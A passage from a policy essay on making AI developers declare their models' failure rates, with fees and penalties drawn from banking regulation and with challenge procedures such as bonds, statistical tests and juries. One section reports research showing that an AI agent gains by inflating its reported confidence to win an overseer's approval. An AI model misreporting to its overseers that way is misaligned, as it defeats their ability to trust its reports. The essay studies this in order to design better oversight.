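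How much this matters depends on the harm and on the amount of evidence. A regulator that bases payment on a large batch of runs, instead of valuing each run separately, can count both kinds of failure and distinguish the combined service from either model alone, except very near the limits. If customers actually see an 8 percent failure rate on both kinds of task, the regulator may be willing to license the service. It should be less willing to license the switching service whose jailbreaks work half the time, because an attacker can try again.

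A declaration scheme offers another way to remove the incentive to mix models, because it doesn't need a pass mark. The developer can declare the coding and email rates separately and pay a fee on each. If the fee rises by the same amount for every additional percentage point, the developer declares a total of 16 points and pays the same for model A, model B or the combined service, so it gains nothing by mixing. If the fee jumped at 10 percent, the developer would again have an incentive to mix.

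## Setting the fee and the penalty

A fee that rises by the same amount for every percentage point of declared risk removes the reward for mixing models, but the designer still has to choose the amount. A tax rate equal to the chance of a sale made the farmer honest, and a closely similar condition applies to risk.

### A fee that balances a bet

Suppose a regulator makes a developer sell contracts that each pay $1 million if a defined failure occurs within a year. The developer declares a probability r and must sell at that price to anyone who asks, so at a declared level of 4 percent a contract costs $40,000. Challengers buy fewer contracts as the price rises. In this invented example they buy

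100(1 − r/0.10)

contracts, which is 60 at a declared level of 4 percent and none at 10 percent.

The developer believes the true probability is 4 percent, so each contract costs it $40,000 on average. Without a fee, it does best by declaring 7 percent. It then sells 30 contracts at $70,000 each and expects a profit of $30,000 on each, or $900,000 in total. At 6 or 8 percent, it would expect a profit of $800,000.

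Now add a fee of f million dollars for each percentage point declared. If R is the declared level in percentage points, the developer's expected result in millions of dollars is

0.1(10 − R)(R − 4) − fR

which is highest at R = 7 − 5f.

| Fee per percentage point | Best declaration | Contracts sold | Expected gain over declaring 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 30 | $900,000 |
| $0.3 million | 5.5% | 45 | $225,000 |
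| $0.6 million | 4% | 60 | None |
| $0.9 million | 2.5% | 75 | $225,000 |

The right fee is $0.6 million because challengers buy 60 contracts at the true level. Raising the price by one point would bring in another $10,000 per contract, or $600,000 in total, and the fee takes away exactly that much. In de Finetti's bet, the opponent could sell tickets as well as buy them, which discouraged setting the price too high. Here challengers can only buy, so the fee has to discourage overpricing instead.

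A regulator that ignores the commercial value of looking safe will set the fee too high. If lowering the declared level by one point also wins the developer $0.4 million of extra business, that business already provides two-thirds of the incentive the fee is meant to provide, and the regulator should charge only $0.2 million per point. If each point wins the developer $1 million, the incentive is too strong even without a fee, and the regulator would have to make the contracts larger.

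As with farms, a single rate does not lead every developer to declare the risk it believes. At $0.6 million per point, a developer that believes its risk is 2 percent declares 3 percent, and one that believes 8 percent declares 6 percent. The regulator could correct this by collecting sealed orders from challengers before the developer declares. Each order would state the most that the challenger would pay for one contract. For each order, the developer would then pay a fee equal to the lower of the declared price and the challenger's offer.

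A challenger might offer up to $50,000 for the contract. If the developer declares a risk of 4 percent, it sells the contract for $40,000, pays that $40,000 as a fee, and bears the risk of paying out $1 million. If it declares 6 percent, there is no sale and it pays a $50,000 fee. The developer is in effect choosing between bearing the risk and paying $50,000 to avoid it. It prefers to bear the risk if it believes the probability is below 5 percent, and to pay if it believes the probability is higher. Declaring its true belief gives it the better outcome on every order, whatever the challengers have offered.

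This version needs no official estimate of demand, but it penalizes inaccurate declarations less than the flat fee does. With the orders in the example, declaring one point too high or too low costs the developer only $50,000 on average, half as much as under the flat fee. A rival could also raise the developer's fee without having to buy anything, by placing orders it expects to fall just below the declared price. Like de Finetti's bet, the scheme can fail if challengers know more than the developer does.

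### When the penalty exceeds what the company owns

A regulator may prefer a plain penalty to a market in contracts. A challenger shows that the declared level is too low, and the developer pays a set amount for each percentage point of the gap. (How much of that money should go to the challenger is a separate question, which bears on collusion.)

Suppose under-declaring saves a developer $2 million per point in fees and lost business, and challengers catch it one time in ten. The penalty must then reach $20 million per point just to offset the saving. At the same odds, California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a false statement would deter only lies worth less than $100,000.

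A company has limited liability, so it cannot lose more than it owns. If this developer can lose at most $50 million, the penalty stops growing once the gap reaches 2.5 points.

| Points under-declared | Saving | Penalty if caught | Average penalty | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $20 million | $2 million | None |
| 2.5 | $5 million | $50 million | $5 million | None |
| 4 | $8 million | $50 million | $5 million | $3 million |
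| 8 | $16 million | $50 million | $5 million | $11 million |

Each point of under-declaration beyond 2.5 saves the company $2 million and adds nothing to the average penalty, so the rule deters small lies but makes large ones profitable. A penalty of $40 million per point would deter small lies more strongly, but under-declaring by more than 2.5 points would still pay, because the company would run out of money at a smaller under-declaration.

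To deter an eight-point lie, the regulator could raise the chance of detection from 10 to 32 percent, or require a bond of $160 million before release. A bond also protects the penalty from other creditors. The failure that refutes a declaration may bring lawsuits from the people it harmed, and the company's $50 million may be gone by the time the adjudicator rules. But a start-up may not be able to raise $160 million, while an established company could easily. Compulsory insurance is another way to put more money behind a declaration.

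A lower fee may be the cheapest remedy. If the whole $2 million saving comes from the fee, cutting the fee to $0.6 million per point reduces the saving on an eight-point lie to $4.8 million, slightly less than the average penalty. The fee has to be high enough to discourage over-declaration, but raising it further makes under-declaration harder to deter.

The example assumes that large lies are no easier to catch than small ones. That is reasonable for a model that hardly anyone tests, but pessimistic where laboratories are already counting failures, because a large gap takes fewer runs to prove. If the chance of being caught rose by 10 percentage points for each point of under-declaration, an eight-point lie would cost $40 million on average and save $16 million.

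Penalties also affect developers that are honest but unsure. Suppose a developer thinks its true failure rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 6 percent. It pays a fee of $2 million for each percentage point it declares, the regulator measures every model exactly, and the penalty is $20 million for each point by which the measured rate exceeds the declared level. The developer does best to declare 5.6 percent, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that the true rate is higher. At that level, declaring slightly more would add $2 million per point in fees and save an expected $2 million per point in penalties. The declared level is therefore a cautious upper bound, and the ratio of fee to penalty determines how cautious. If the regulator measures only one model in ten and leaves the penalty unchanged, the same developer has no reason to declare more than 2 percent.

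### Banks that name their own maximum loss

A bank regulator once proposed a scheme that worked this way. Regulators make banks fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses fall on shareholders before depositors or the public insurance fund. The amount should depend on the risk a bank takes, which the bank knows better than its regulator.

The Federal Reserve's *Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (1995) asked for comments on the pre-commitment approach. A bank would choose how much capital to hold against trading losses and commit to keeping its losses below that amount for a set period, such as three or six months. If losses went over, the regulator would fine the bank, raise its future capital requirement or restrict its trading. The penalty would grow with the excess loss.

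The proposal has no separate fee, because capital is already expensive for a bank to hold. Kobayakawa (1998), in *Designing Incentive-Compatible Regulation in Banking*, sets out the bank's choice in one line. If an extra dollar of capital costs η and the fine is ρ for each dollar of excess loss, the bank adds capital until

η = ρ × (the chance that losses exceed its capital).

If capital costs 1 cent per dollar for the period and the fine is $1 per dollar of loss above the declared figure, the bank chooses a figure that its losses have a 1 percent chance of exceeding. A regulator that wants more caution can raise the fine.

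Kobayakawa objects that riskier banks do not always commit more capital. For example, one bank might lose $10 million in one quarter out of five, and another $100 million in one quarter out of 200. Under the 1 percent rule, the first commits $10 million and the second commits nothing, because its chance of any loss is only half a percent. An AI developer whose model failed very rarely but disastrously would behave like the second bank, and a regulator that ranked models by declared level would put that model among the safest.

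A fine above $2 per dollar would make the second bank commit the full $100 million, but the regulator would have to know about the rare loss to know that the fine should be that high. Kobayakawa suggests letting banks choose from a menu of capital levels, each with its own penalty rate. Parkinson (1998), then an official in the Federal Reserve's research division, replies in *Commentary* that designing such a menu takes detailed knowledge of each bank's opportunities and costs, which regulators do not and realistically cannot have.

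The Federal Reserve saw a danger in leniency, because banks would have to be reasonably certain that a breach would bring a penalty. It still wanted to be able to suspend penalties when extreme price movements threatened the whole financial system, but it would not have excused a bank merely because its penalty was very costly. An AI regulator would face a similar choice if one new jailbreak worked on every leading model in the same week. Waiving the penalties might be sensible afterwards, but developers that expected a waiver would leave shared weaknesses out of their declarations.

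### A penalty that fails when it is needed

Kupiec and O'Brien conceded in their 1995 proposal that the incentives work only if a bank expects to stay in business, since a bank need not care about a fine that it would owe only after becoming insolvent. They examined this weakness in *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (1997). In their model, the government insures deposits at a flat price. Shareholders keep the profits from a risky bet and can leave the insurer with losses larger than the bank is worth. A bank that gambles everything can lose at most its franchise value, the worth of its future business, and no fine can add to that loss.

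Kupiec and O'Brien simulated 12 invented banks and added up the subsidy each received from underpriced deposit insurance. A fine of $1 per dollar of excess loss cut the total subsidy by 69 percent. A $2 fine cut it by 85 percent, and a $3 fine by 86 percent. Most banks had stopped gambling at the lower rates, and a few kept large subsidies whatever the fine. They conclude that those few need more direct regulation. They also suggest charging lower penalty rates to banks with more capital, since a bank whose shareholders have a lot at stake needs less discouragement.

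Marshall and Venkataraman (1997), in *Bank Capital Standards for Market Risk*, reached a more favourable result. Pre-commitment beat conventional capital requirements under most of the assumptions they tried, even by the banks' own measure. The best fine was less than 5 percent of the excess loss for a bank with a high franchise value, but it could exceed 30 percent for a bank with a low one. However, they assume that the regulator can observe each bank's franchise value and loan quality, which removes much of the information problem.

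Dowd (2002) makes the harshest criticism in *Assessing the Pre‐Commitment Approach to Bank Capital Regulation*, arguing that the approach works only when banks have unlimited capital and so cannot fail, in which case nobody needs it. That seems too sweeping, since most of the banks in Kupiec and O'Brien's simulation could fail and still responded to the fine because they had valuable business to protect. But it describes the dangerous cases well. An AI company with large profits and years of expected business would probably take a $50 million penalty seriously, but one with six months of cash left, betting on one release, might not.

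Kupiec and O'Brien also found that a bank might respond by shifting its risk-taking from trading to loans, which the fine did not cover. Similarly, a fee on file deletions could lead a developer to reduce deletions by allowing more of another failure that it did not have to declare.

People inside a company have limited liability too. *Agency incentives and reputational distortions* (Daripa and Varotto, 1997) points out that managers choose the risks but shareholders pay the fine. A manager whose gamble succeeds may become a star for making large profits, while one whose gamble fails at worst loses a job. Shareholders can rein in such managers only by giving up some profit, so they don't control managers tightly enough to rule out very risky investments. An AI executive who signs the declaration and whose bonus depends on a launch date may have little reason to fear a penalty that arrives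 two years later.

### A trial without losses

Ten large banks, including Citicorp, J.P. Morgan and Swiss Bank Corporation, tried pre-commitment from October 1996 to September 1997. Before each quarter, each bank told its regulator how much capital it was committing, and afterwards it reported its trading result. According to *Pilot Exercise* (Considine, 1998), the banks' own account, no bank lost more than it had committed. The banks concluded that the approach was a viable alternative to existing rules.

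Parkinson was unimpressed because every bank made a trading profit in every quarter, so none would have breached even a commitment of zero. Considine acknowledges that markets were only moderately volatile and trading results generally favourable. But even in ordinary markets, results from ten banks over four quarters could not have shown much. If each bank had chosen a figure that it had a 1 percent chance of breaching each quarter, and the outcomes were independent, the chance of no breaches would have been 67 percent.

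The banks' figures differed widely. One bank's quarterly profit was between five and seven times its committed capital, while another's was always less than its commitment. The first bank may have been very good at limiting losses, or it may have committed too little. The banks attributed the spread to differences in their business and their approach to risk, but a year of profits was not enough to tell whether they were right. Most of the commitments were well below what the existing rules would have required. The banks took this as evidence that the requirements were too high, but under-declaration would produce the same result.

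The trial left the penalty open. The banks had assumed that disclosing a breach would be the only penalty, and wanted it that way. Daripa and Varotto argue that disclosure would affect banks unevenly. At a large bank with a small trading business, news of a breach could raise the whole bank's borrowing costs out of all proportion to what it could earn from trading. Such a bank would commit too much capital and trade too little, even though such banks are best able to bear trading risk. In AI, disclosure would probably deter a company with a famous search engine more than a little-known start-up, regardless of which had the more dangerous model.

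By 1998, international bank supervisors were not actively considering pre-commitment. Parkinson proposed a compromise in which a bank could choose its own figure above a minimum, but would return to stricter official rules for a long period after a breach. That penalty would work without a large fine, provided the bank survived.

### How banks reported risk when it cost them money

Banks did later declare their own risk under a different rule, and economists have checked the results. Each bank used its own model to calculate its value-at-risk, the loss it expected to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Regulators multiplied that figure to set the capital the bank had to hold against trading risk, so a lower figure saved the bank money. They also counted the days the bank lost more than its stated figure.

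| Breaches in the past year | Multiplier | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 3 | None |
| 5–9 | Rises with each breach, up to 4 | The bank has to show that its model is sound |
| 10 or more | 4 | The regulator can suspend the bank's own model |

This rule makes under-reporting unusually easy to study. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, but its losses should still exceed the reported figure on about one day in 100. If losses exceed the figure more often when the bank has more to gain from a low one, the bank is probably under-reporting.

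*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly reports from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A bank that stated its risk accurately would have had about 0.63 breaches per quarter. The actual average was 0.54, but the rate rose from 0.09 in 2002–06 to 1.52 in 2007–09, then fell to 0.15 in 2010–13. The banks overstated their risk in good years and greatly understated it in the financial crisis.

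Turbulent markets alone could explain that pattern, so Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter, and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity (the shareholders' stake) fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. Using some simplifying assumptions, they estimate that such a bank reported about 20 percent less risk than a truthful one. This fits the number of breaches reasonably well, because if trading results followed a bell curve, losses would exceed a figure that was 20 percent too low about three times as often as they should.

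The effect was larger at banks with bigger trading businesses and after a fall in the share price, when raising new capital is harder. The declarations were least accurate in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, when regulators most needed them. In that quarter, the same fall in equity went with 4.35 more breaches.

A possible innocent explanation is that poor models caused some banks both to lose capital in the crisis and to keep having breaches afterwards. Begley and colleagues tested this using the jump in consequences at five breaches. A bank with four breaches in the past three quarters expects about one more in the next quarter, so it expects extra scrutiny anyway and has less to lose from under-reporting. Banks with two or three breaches in the past three quarters averaged 0.50 breaches in the next quarter, while banks with four to seven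 averaged 2.48.

That difference is striking, but only 24 of the 445 observations in this part of the study came from banks that had just crossed the threshold. A bank with six recent breaches may also have a worse model than a bank with two. Stronger evidence is that low equity predicted further breaches more strongly among banks above the threshold than among those below it, which poor models alone would not explain. The evidence favours deliberate under-reporting but does not quite rule out poor models.

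The rule was also flawed because regulators applied the higher multiplier to the bank's own reported figure. An honest bank held capital equal to three times its true value-at-risk. A bank that reported 25 percent too little and incurred the highest multiplier held four times three-quarters of its true value-at-risk, which is the same amount. Apart from extra scrutiny and the risk of losing its model, the only consequence was that it had to hold the capital it should have held from the start. A penalty for an AI developer should depend on the demonstrated failure rate or the size of the gap, never on the declared level alone.

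Studies of bank loans found a similar pattern using different methods. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) compared banks that had lent jointly to the same borrower and were therefore estimating the same risk. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. An earlier version, *Banks' incentives and the quality of internal risk models*, found differences of up to one percentage point in the estimated chance of default, which could improve a typical loan portfolio's main capital ratio by as much as 33 percent.

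*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that German banks systematically under-reported the risk of their loans after regulators began to rely on the banks' models, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Behn and colleagues found that actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks had estimated.

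Banks can understate their risk without lying outright by choosing a method that gives a low number. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) found that reported risk varied with the type of simulation, the period over which losses were measured and the amount of past data used. Banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods, and banks that used a more lenient type of simulation reported lower risk but actually had higher risk. An AI developer has similar freedom if it can choose the instructions, tasks and failure detector used to calculate its declared rate.

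Wrong figures are easier to detect at banks than at AI developers. Markets test a bank's figure every trading day, and the regulator needs only to count the breaches, but nobody learns that an AI developer's figure is wrong until someone runs the model or a customer reports a failure. The banking evidence may also be too pessimistic, because the penalty was mild and came late, and outsiders could not profit from exposing a bad figure. It still shows that declarations deserve the most attention when they come from companies that are short of money, in the months when money is tightest.

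### When the declared level decides whether a model is released

Under the fee, each point off the declared level saves the developer a little money. A regulator might also forbid the release of any model whose declared level is above some limit. A small change in the declared level can then decide whether the developer may release the model, so it can be worth as much as the whole product.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, study this problem for AI agents, not companies. An agent reports how confident it is that an action will succeed, and a human overseer approves the action only if the reported confidence is high enough. The agent earns a score for accurate reports, which on its own would make honesty the best policy, and a separate reward when it is allowed to act. Under the scoring rule they use, the cost of a false report grows with the square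 of the error. An agent whose true confidence is below the threshold therefore does best to exaggerate whenever

(value of approval) > (weight on accuracy) × (threshold − true confidence)².

However large the weight on accuracy, an agent close enough to the threshold gains by exaggerating.

The sealed-order scheme described earlier has the same mathematical form, with a cost of $50,000 times the square of the error in percentage points. Suppose the regulator allows release only at a declared level of 3 percent or less, and release is worth $5 million to the developer. A developer that believes its risk is 4 percent would lose $50,000 on average by declaring 3 percent but gain $5 million from release. At a believed risk of 10 percent, the average loss would still be only $2.45 million. Developers across this range would therefore all declare 3 percent, and the regulator could not tell them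 apart, just as Taiwan's tax offices learned little from owners who all declared 80 percent of the official value.

The regulator could raise the payout on each contract from $1 million to $100 million. If challengers still bought as many contracts, only developers that believed their risk was between 3 and 4 percent would gain by misreporting it. A regulator that wanted to keep out models above 4 percent could then set the limit at 3 percent and accept that some developers would understate their risk. But a developer that declared 3 percent would have sold 70 contracts and would owe $7 billion if the failure occurred. Very few developers could pay that, so limited liability would make the larger payout ineffective. Releasing a leading model is also likely to be worth far more than $5 million.

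Developers would still have a reason to under-declare if the sharp limit were replaced with a gradual one. If each point off the declared level raised the chance of approval by ten percentage points, each point off would be worth $0.5 million to this developer. With the original $1 million contracts, it would under-declare by up to five points. Lovén and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a sharp threshold is still the overseer's best rule, even though it encourages exaggeration.

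Earlier work by Chen and colleagues offers a solution in theory. The decision-maker sometimes chooses at random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen regardless of the report, and adjusts the score to compensate for options it rarely chooses. A regulator using this method would have to allow the release of some models that their own developers had declared too dangerous, which would be hard to justify.

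It seems safer to base the release decision mainly on evidence the developer does not control, such as tests by a government agency, and to use the declared level to set the fee and decide where to look first. A threshold would still give some developers a reason to misreport, but fewer of them if exceeding it had a smaller consequence. If a declared level above 3 percent led only to an inspection that cost the developer $200,000, then with the original $1 million contracts, only developers that believed their risk was between 3 and 5 percent would gain by declaring 3 percent.

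## Running a challenge

Every penalty described so far depends on somebody proving that a declaration is wrong. For the file-editing agent, a challenger must prove, over the objections of the company that built it, that the agent deletes files outside its folder more often than once in 10,000 uses.

### Who may challenge, and what they may test

The widest rule lets anyone challenge a declaration, including customers who have lost files, rival companies with good testing teams, and hobbyists. It also avoids a weakness of Taiwan's land tax, which relied on a single enforcer with little money. A narrower rule admits only accredited laboratories. Their work would be easier to check, and a regulator could withdraw accreditation from a careless laboratory, but there are few of them and some have close ties to developers.

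The choice can depend on what a challenger needs to see. Anyone could count deleted files, because that takes only the model's public interface. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose rules for independent audits of AI companies and treat this kind of access, with generous limits on the number of requests, as the minimum. To test some claims, challengers need more, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs, its weights (the numbers that training produced), or a version without safeguards. A developer has good reason to refuse these to strangers, so a rule could reserve them for accredited challengers.

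Both sides need protection when a challenger gets deep access to a model. In a secure test environment, the challenger can probe the model without copying it, and the developer can't watch the tests and train the model to pass them. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have taken part in a trial of such technology, though only on small, non-production systems. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate reason, as financial auditors do. In a declaration scheme, the adjudicator could accept the challenger's estimate unless the developer opened the model to testing.

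Developers also update their models often, so they should have to keep a working copy of every version covered by a declaration. Otherwise a developer could withdraw a model after a complaint and leave the adjudicator with nothing to test.

A challenger also needs permission. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited safety research, so researchers risked losing their accounts or being sued. American researchers could also be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a section of copyright law that forbids getting around technical locks. More than 350 researchers and advocates had signed an open letter that March asking for a safe harbour, a promise that people who follow set rules will not be punished. Klyman and colleagues argued that an exemption from the copyright rule would not be enough,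 because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would still apply.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still asking for a safe harbour that would protect researchers from account suspensions as well as lawsuits, provided they test in good faith, disclose their findings responsibly and do not misuse sensitive information. Developers could promise this protection in their terms of service without waiting for a law. A declaration scheme would have to require it, because a challenge right is of little use to a laboratory if the developer can close its account partway through testing.

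### What the challenger stakes

A bond discourages weak challenges, because the challenger loses it if the adjudicator rejects the case. The larger the bond is compared with the reward, the surer the challenger has to be of winning. With a reward of $100,000 and a bond of $10,000, filing pays if the chance of winning is above 9 percent. Raising the bond to $100,000 raises that threshold to 50 percent.

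*A New Incentive Model For Content Trust* (Barbosa, Kirshner and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for online content rather than AI models. An author deposits a "veracity bond" behind a factual claim, and anyone who disputes the claim deposits a counter-bond of the same size. A randomly chosen jury decides by majority, and the loser's bond is split among the winner, the jurors and the system's operator. Jurors also post smaller bonds, which they lose if they fail to vote or if other users rate their written reasons poorly.

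Requiring equal bonds would shut out most people who might challenge an AI company. If the developer posted a $50 million bond, a university laboratory would have to post $50 million too. Since the winner receives only part of the loser's bond, even a rich challenger would need a more than 50% chance of winning to break even on average. The design also assumes that enough people will check claims and sit on juries. Barbosa and colleagues call their paper exploratory and report no trial of the design.

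*Operator* (Shi and Joo, 2025) comes closer to a declaration scheme. In its protocol, someone stakes money on a claim, and anyone may challenge the claim within a set period. A verifier, who also has money at stake, rules on the dispute. Anyone may then challenge the ruling, and the process repeats until a ruling goes unchallenged. One application is a claim about an AI model, for instance that it rejects prohibited content. If the claim fails in real use, challengers profit by exposing it.

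The incentive rests on a short calculation. If checking a claim costs F, the claim is false with probability P, and a successful challenger wins the bond B, the challenger expects to gain

P × B − F

so checking pays when B is larger than F/P. With a bond of $1 million and a checking cost of $20,000, it pays to check any claim that has more than a 2 percent chance of being false.

Shi and Joo's conclusion that honesty is then everyone's best policy can't be quite right. If every developer were honest, P would be zero and no bond would be large enough to make checking worthwhile. Once challengers stopped checking, a developer could safely make a false claim. In the example, the incentives could hold false claims to about 2 percent but not eliminate them. Shi and Joo partly address this by suggesting that a scheme pay some challengers to investigate whether or not they expect a profit. They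 also assume that somebody can detect and demonstrate any error at finite cost, which is doubtful for a failure that happens once in ten million uses. They too report no trial.

For AI declarations, a modest fixed bond seems better than a matching one. It could cover the cost of a hearing, and the adjudicator could return it to a challenger whose evidence was genuine but insufficient.

### How many failures are enough

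If the agent's declared level is accurate, 10,000 random trials will produce one deletion on average. They will produce two or more about a quarter of the time, so two deletions are only weak evidence against the declaration. An adjudicator could treat four or more deletions as a refutation, accepting that about 2 percent of accurate declarations would fail this test by chance.

The test will also miss some false declarations. If the true rate is 5 in 10,000, it refutes the declaration about 74 percent of the time. The table shows the chances for larger tests. In each, the number of failures required for a refutation is set to keep wrongful refutations below 2 percent.

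| Random trials | Failures required | Succeeds if the declaration is accurate | Succeeds if the true rate is 2 in 10,000 | Succeeds if the true rate is 5 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 1.9% | 14% | 74% |
| 20,000 | 6 | 1.7% | 21% | 93% |
| 100,000 | 18 | 1.4% | 70% | Almost always |

A fivefold understatement is fairly cheap to expose, but a developer that declares half its true rate is safe from anyone who can't afford about 100,000 runs, which would cost $50,000 at 50 cents a run. A regulator that worries about small understatements has to make large tests affordable or accept more wrongful refutations.

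These figures assume that the challenger draws tasks at random from the class the declaration covers and that the runs are independent. Running 100 tasks 100 times each doesn't meet the independence condition. If one task confuses the agent, that task alone could produce dozens of deletions, and the laboratory would have found one bad task rather than a high overall rate.

### Looking more than once

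The 2 percent figure also assumes that the laboratory decides in advance to do 10,000 runs and counts the failures once, at the end. A laboratory that checks after every run has more chances to refute an accurate declaration by luck. If the declaration is accurate, at least one deletion within the first 200 runs, at least two within the first 2,100, and at least three within the first 5,600 each have a less than 2 percent chance of happening. A laboratory that stopped as soon as it saw any of these would refute an accurate declaration about 6 percent of the time within 10,000 runs. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a laboratory that carried on indefinitely in this way would be certain to succeed eventually.

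They recommend tests that stay valid however often the tester checks the results. Such a test works as a series of imaginary bets against the declaration. For the file-editing agent, the challenger starts with $1. Each deletion multiplies the money by five, and each run without one shrinks it by 0.04 percent. If the declared rate of 1 in 10,000 is correct, gains and losses balance on average, so the challenger gains no advantage by choosing when to stop, and the chance of ever reaching $50 is at most one in 50.

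The adjudicator can therefore let the challenger check the results at any time, and rule that the declaration is false if the money reaches $50. Four deletions in 10,000 runs leave about $11, which is not enough, but five leave about $57. Being able to check at any time therefore means that the challenger needs one extra deletion at 10,000 runs. It also gives quick results when the agent is much worse than declared, because four deletions within the first 6,300 runs would be enough.

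Several challengers create the same problem as one who keeps testing. If 50 laboratories each ran the simple 10,000-trial test on an accurate declaration, the chance that at least one would find four or more deletions by chance alone would be about 62 percent. The other laboratories would probably not report their results, so the adjudicator would see only the high counts.

Betting tests make it easy to combine results. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that the sums from independent tests can be multiplied and still give a valid test. If one laboratory has turned its $1 into $10 and another has reached $8, neither has refuted the declaration alone, but multiplying their results gives $80. A third laboratory that is down to 2 cents would reduce the product to $1.60, so leaving it out would be misleading. Challengers should therefore have to register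 each test before it starts, and the adjudicator could keep a single running product for each declaration that includes every registered run.

### What a deliberate search can prove

Many testers look for weak spots rather than sampling at random, and when they find one they test it further. If a developer has declared that its agent never deletes files outside its folder, a single such deletion refutes the claim, however long the search took. A single working attack can likewise refute a declared cost of attack. But if the developer has declared a rate of 1 in 10,000, forty deletions found by deliberate search do not refute it, because the tester chose tasks on which the agent was likely to fail, and customers may rarely give it such tasks.

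Zhou and colleagues show that searching can still refute a useful kind of claim that falls between "the system never fails" and a claim about its average failure rate. For example, a developer could declare that the failure rate stays below some ceiling in every category that makes up at least 5 percent of use. A challenger could then pick a category they suspect is weak and sample at random within it. The minimum size prevents a challenger from defining a category that contains only one bad request.

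One case study used an AI system that reads clinical notes and records facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use. The system agreed with human annotators 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent depending on the kind of fact. It would therefore have met a declared minimum of 83 percent if that applied to the average, but not if it applied to every category. In simulations, an auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 cases. With less targeted tests, the same flawed systems often passed.

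A failed challenge therefore shows little about a model unless the challenger was good at finding failures. If nobody challenges a declaration, that shows even less. Barbosa and colleagues note that a claim may go unchallenged because it is obviously true, because nobody cares about it, or because the people who could judge it have not seen it. A developer should not be able to advertise an unchallenged declaration as a verified one.

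### Deciders with a stake in the result

Rerunning a test is mechanical, but somebody has to rule on whether the tasks were fair and whether a failure counts. This could be a regulator's staff, an arbitrator, a court or a jury of experts.

Barbosa and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the jury pool conspires, the conspirators have less than a 0.2 percent chance of controlling a 21-member jury. But few people understand advanced AI, and Brundage and colleagues observe that many of them own shares in the companies concerned. If 40 percent of a large pool favoured the developer and voted together, they would control a 21-member jury about 17 percent of the time.

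Disputes on Polymarket, a website where people bet on world events, show how challenges work in practice. Its main international site uses UMA, an oracle, which is a system that supplies a blockchain with facts about the outside world. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, and the answer stands unless someone disputes it by posting an equal bond. After a second dispute over the same question, holders of UMA's cryptocurrency vote, with one vote per token. Those who vote with the minority lose part of their stake to the majority.

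Devor (2026), in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, examined a random sample of 50 questions decided by such votes. In 36 of them, some voters had bets on the outcome, and they always voted the way they had bet. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, replied that these votes did not change any result. People also bet on what they believe, so a vote that matches a bet does not prove dishonesty. The Defiant reports that The Wall Street Journal found voters with a stake in only about one dispute in five, so the size of the problem is uncertain. However, according to Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, the Journal's analysis linked at least 60 percent of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In most disputes, the ten largest holders cast more than half the votes.

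Paying voters to agree with the majority encourages them to guess how others will vote. One Polymarket question was whether President Trump had talked to China's president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. Trump said he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. After a holder of roughly 10 percent of the votes announced a "yes" vote, the market's odds of "yes" rose as high as 96.5 percent without any new news. Polymarket then published a clarification that supported "no". Dozens of voters switched, and the answer became "no".

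In a 2025 dispute, Polymarket's users had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to an American minerals deal before April. No agreement existed, but a large token holder voted "yes" in the vote to settle the bet, and "yes" won. Polymarket conceded that its users had not expected this result but refused refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) blame the failure on the vote being final, which left no independent check on the voters. They propose letting anyone who posts a bond appeal a disputed vote to a more trusted body, which could confiscate the stakes of those who voted wrongly.

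When voters stake their own money on a ruling, the money needed to control the vote must be at least as much as the gain from a false result. If a false ruling would save a developer $10 million and half the votes are enough to win, the voters must together stake $20 million. For a jury of 21, that is nearly $1 million each, which few experts could afford. An AI scheme therefore can't rely on jurors' own money to keep them honest. It seems safer to use salaried adjudicators who hold no shares in AI companies and whose pay doesn't depend on how they rule.

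### When the wording is in dispute

Many of UMA's disputes have been more about the question than the facts. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 recorded votes, of which 54 percent ended in a finding that someone had proposed an answer too early. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran was stuck because of a dispute over whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*).

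Rules also change after people have started to rely on them. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, matched clarifications of Polymarket's questions to requests for an answer from the oracle. In 83 percent of the matches, the clarification came after the request had opened but before anyone had proposed an answer.

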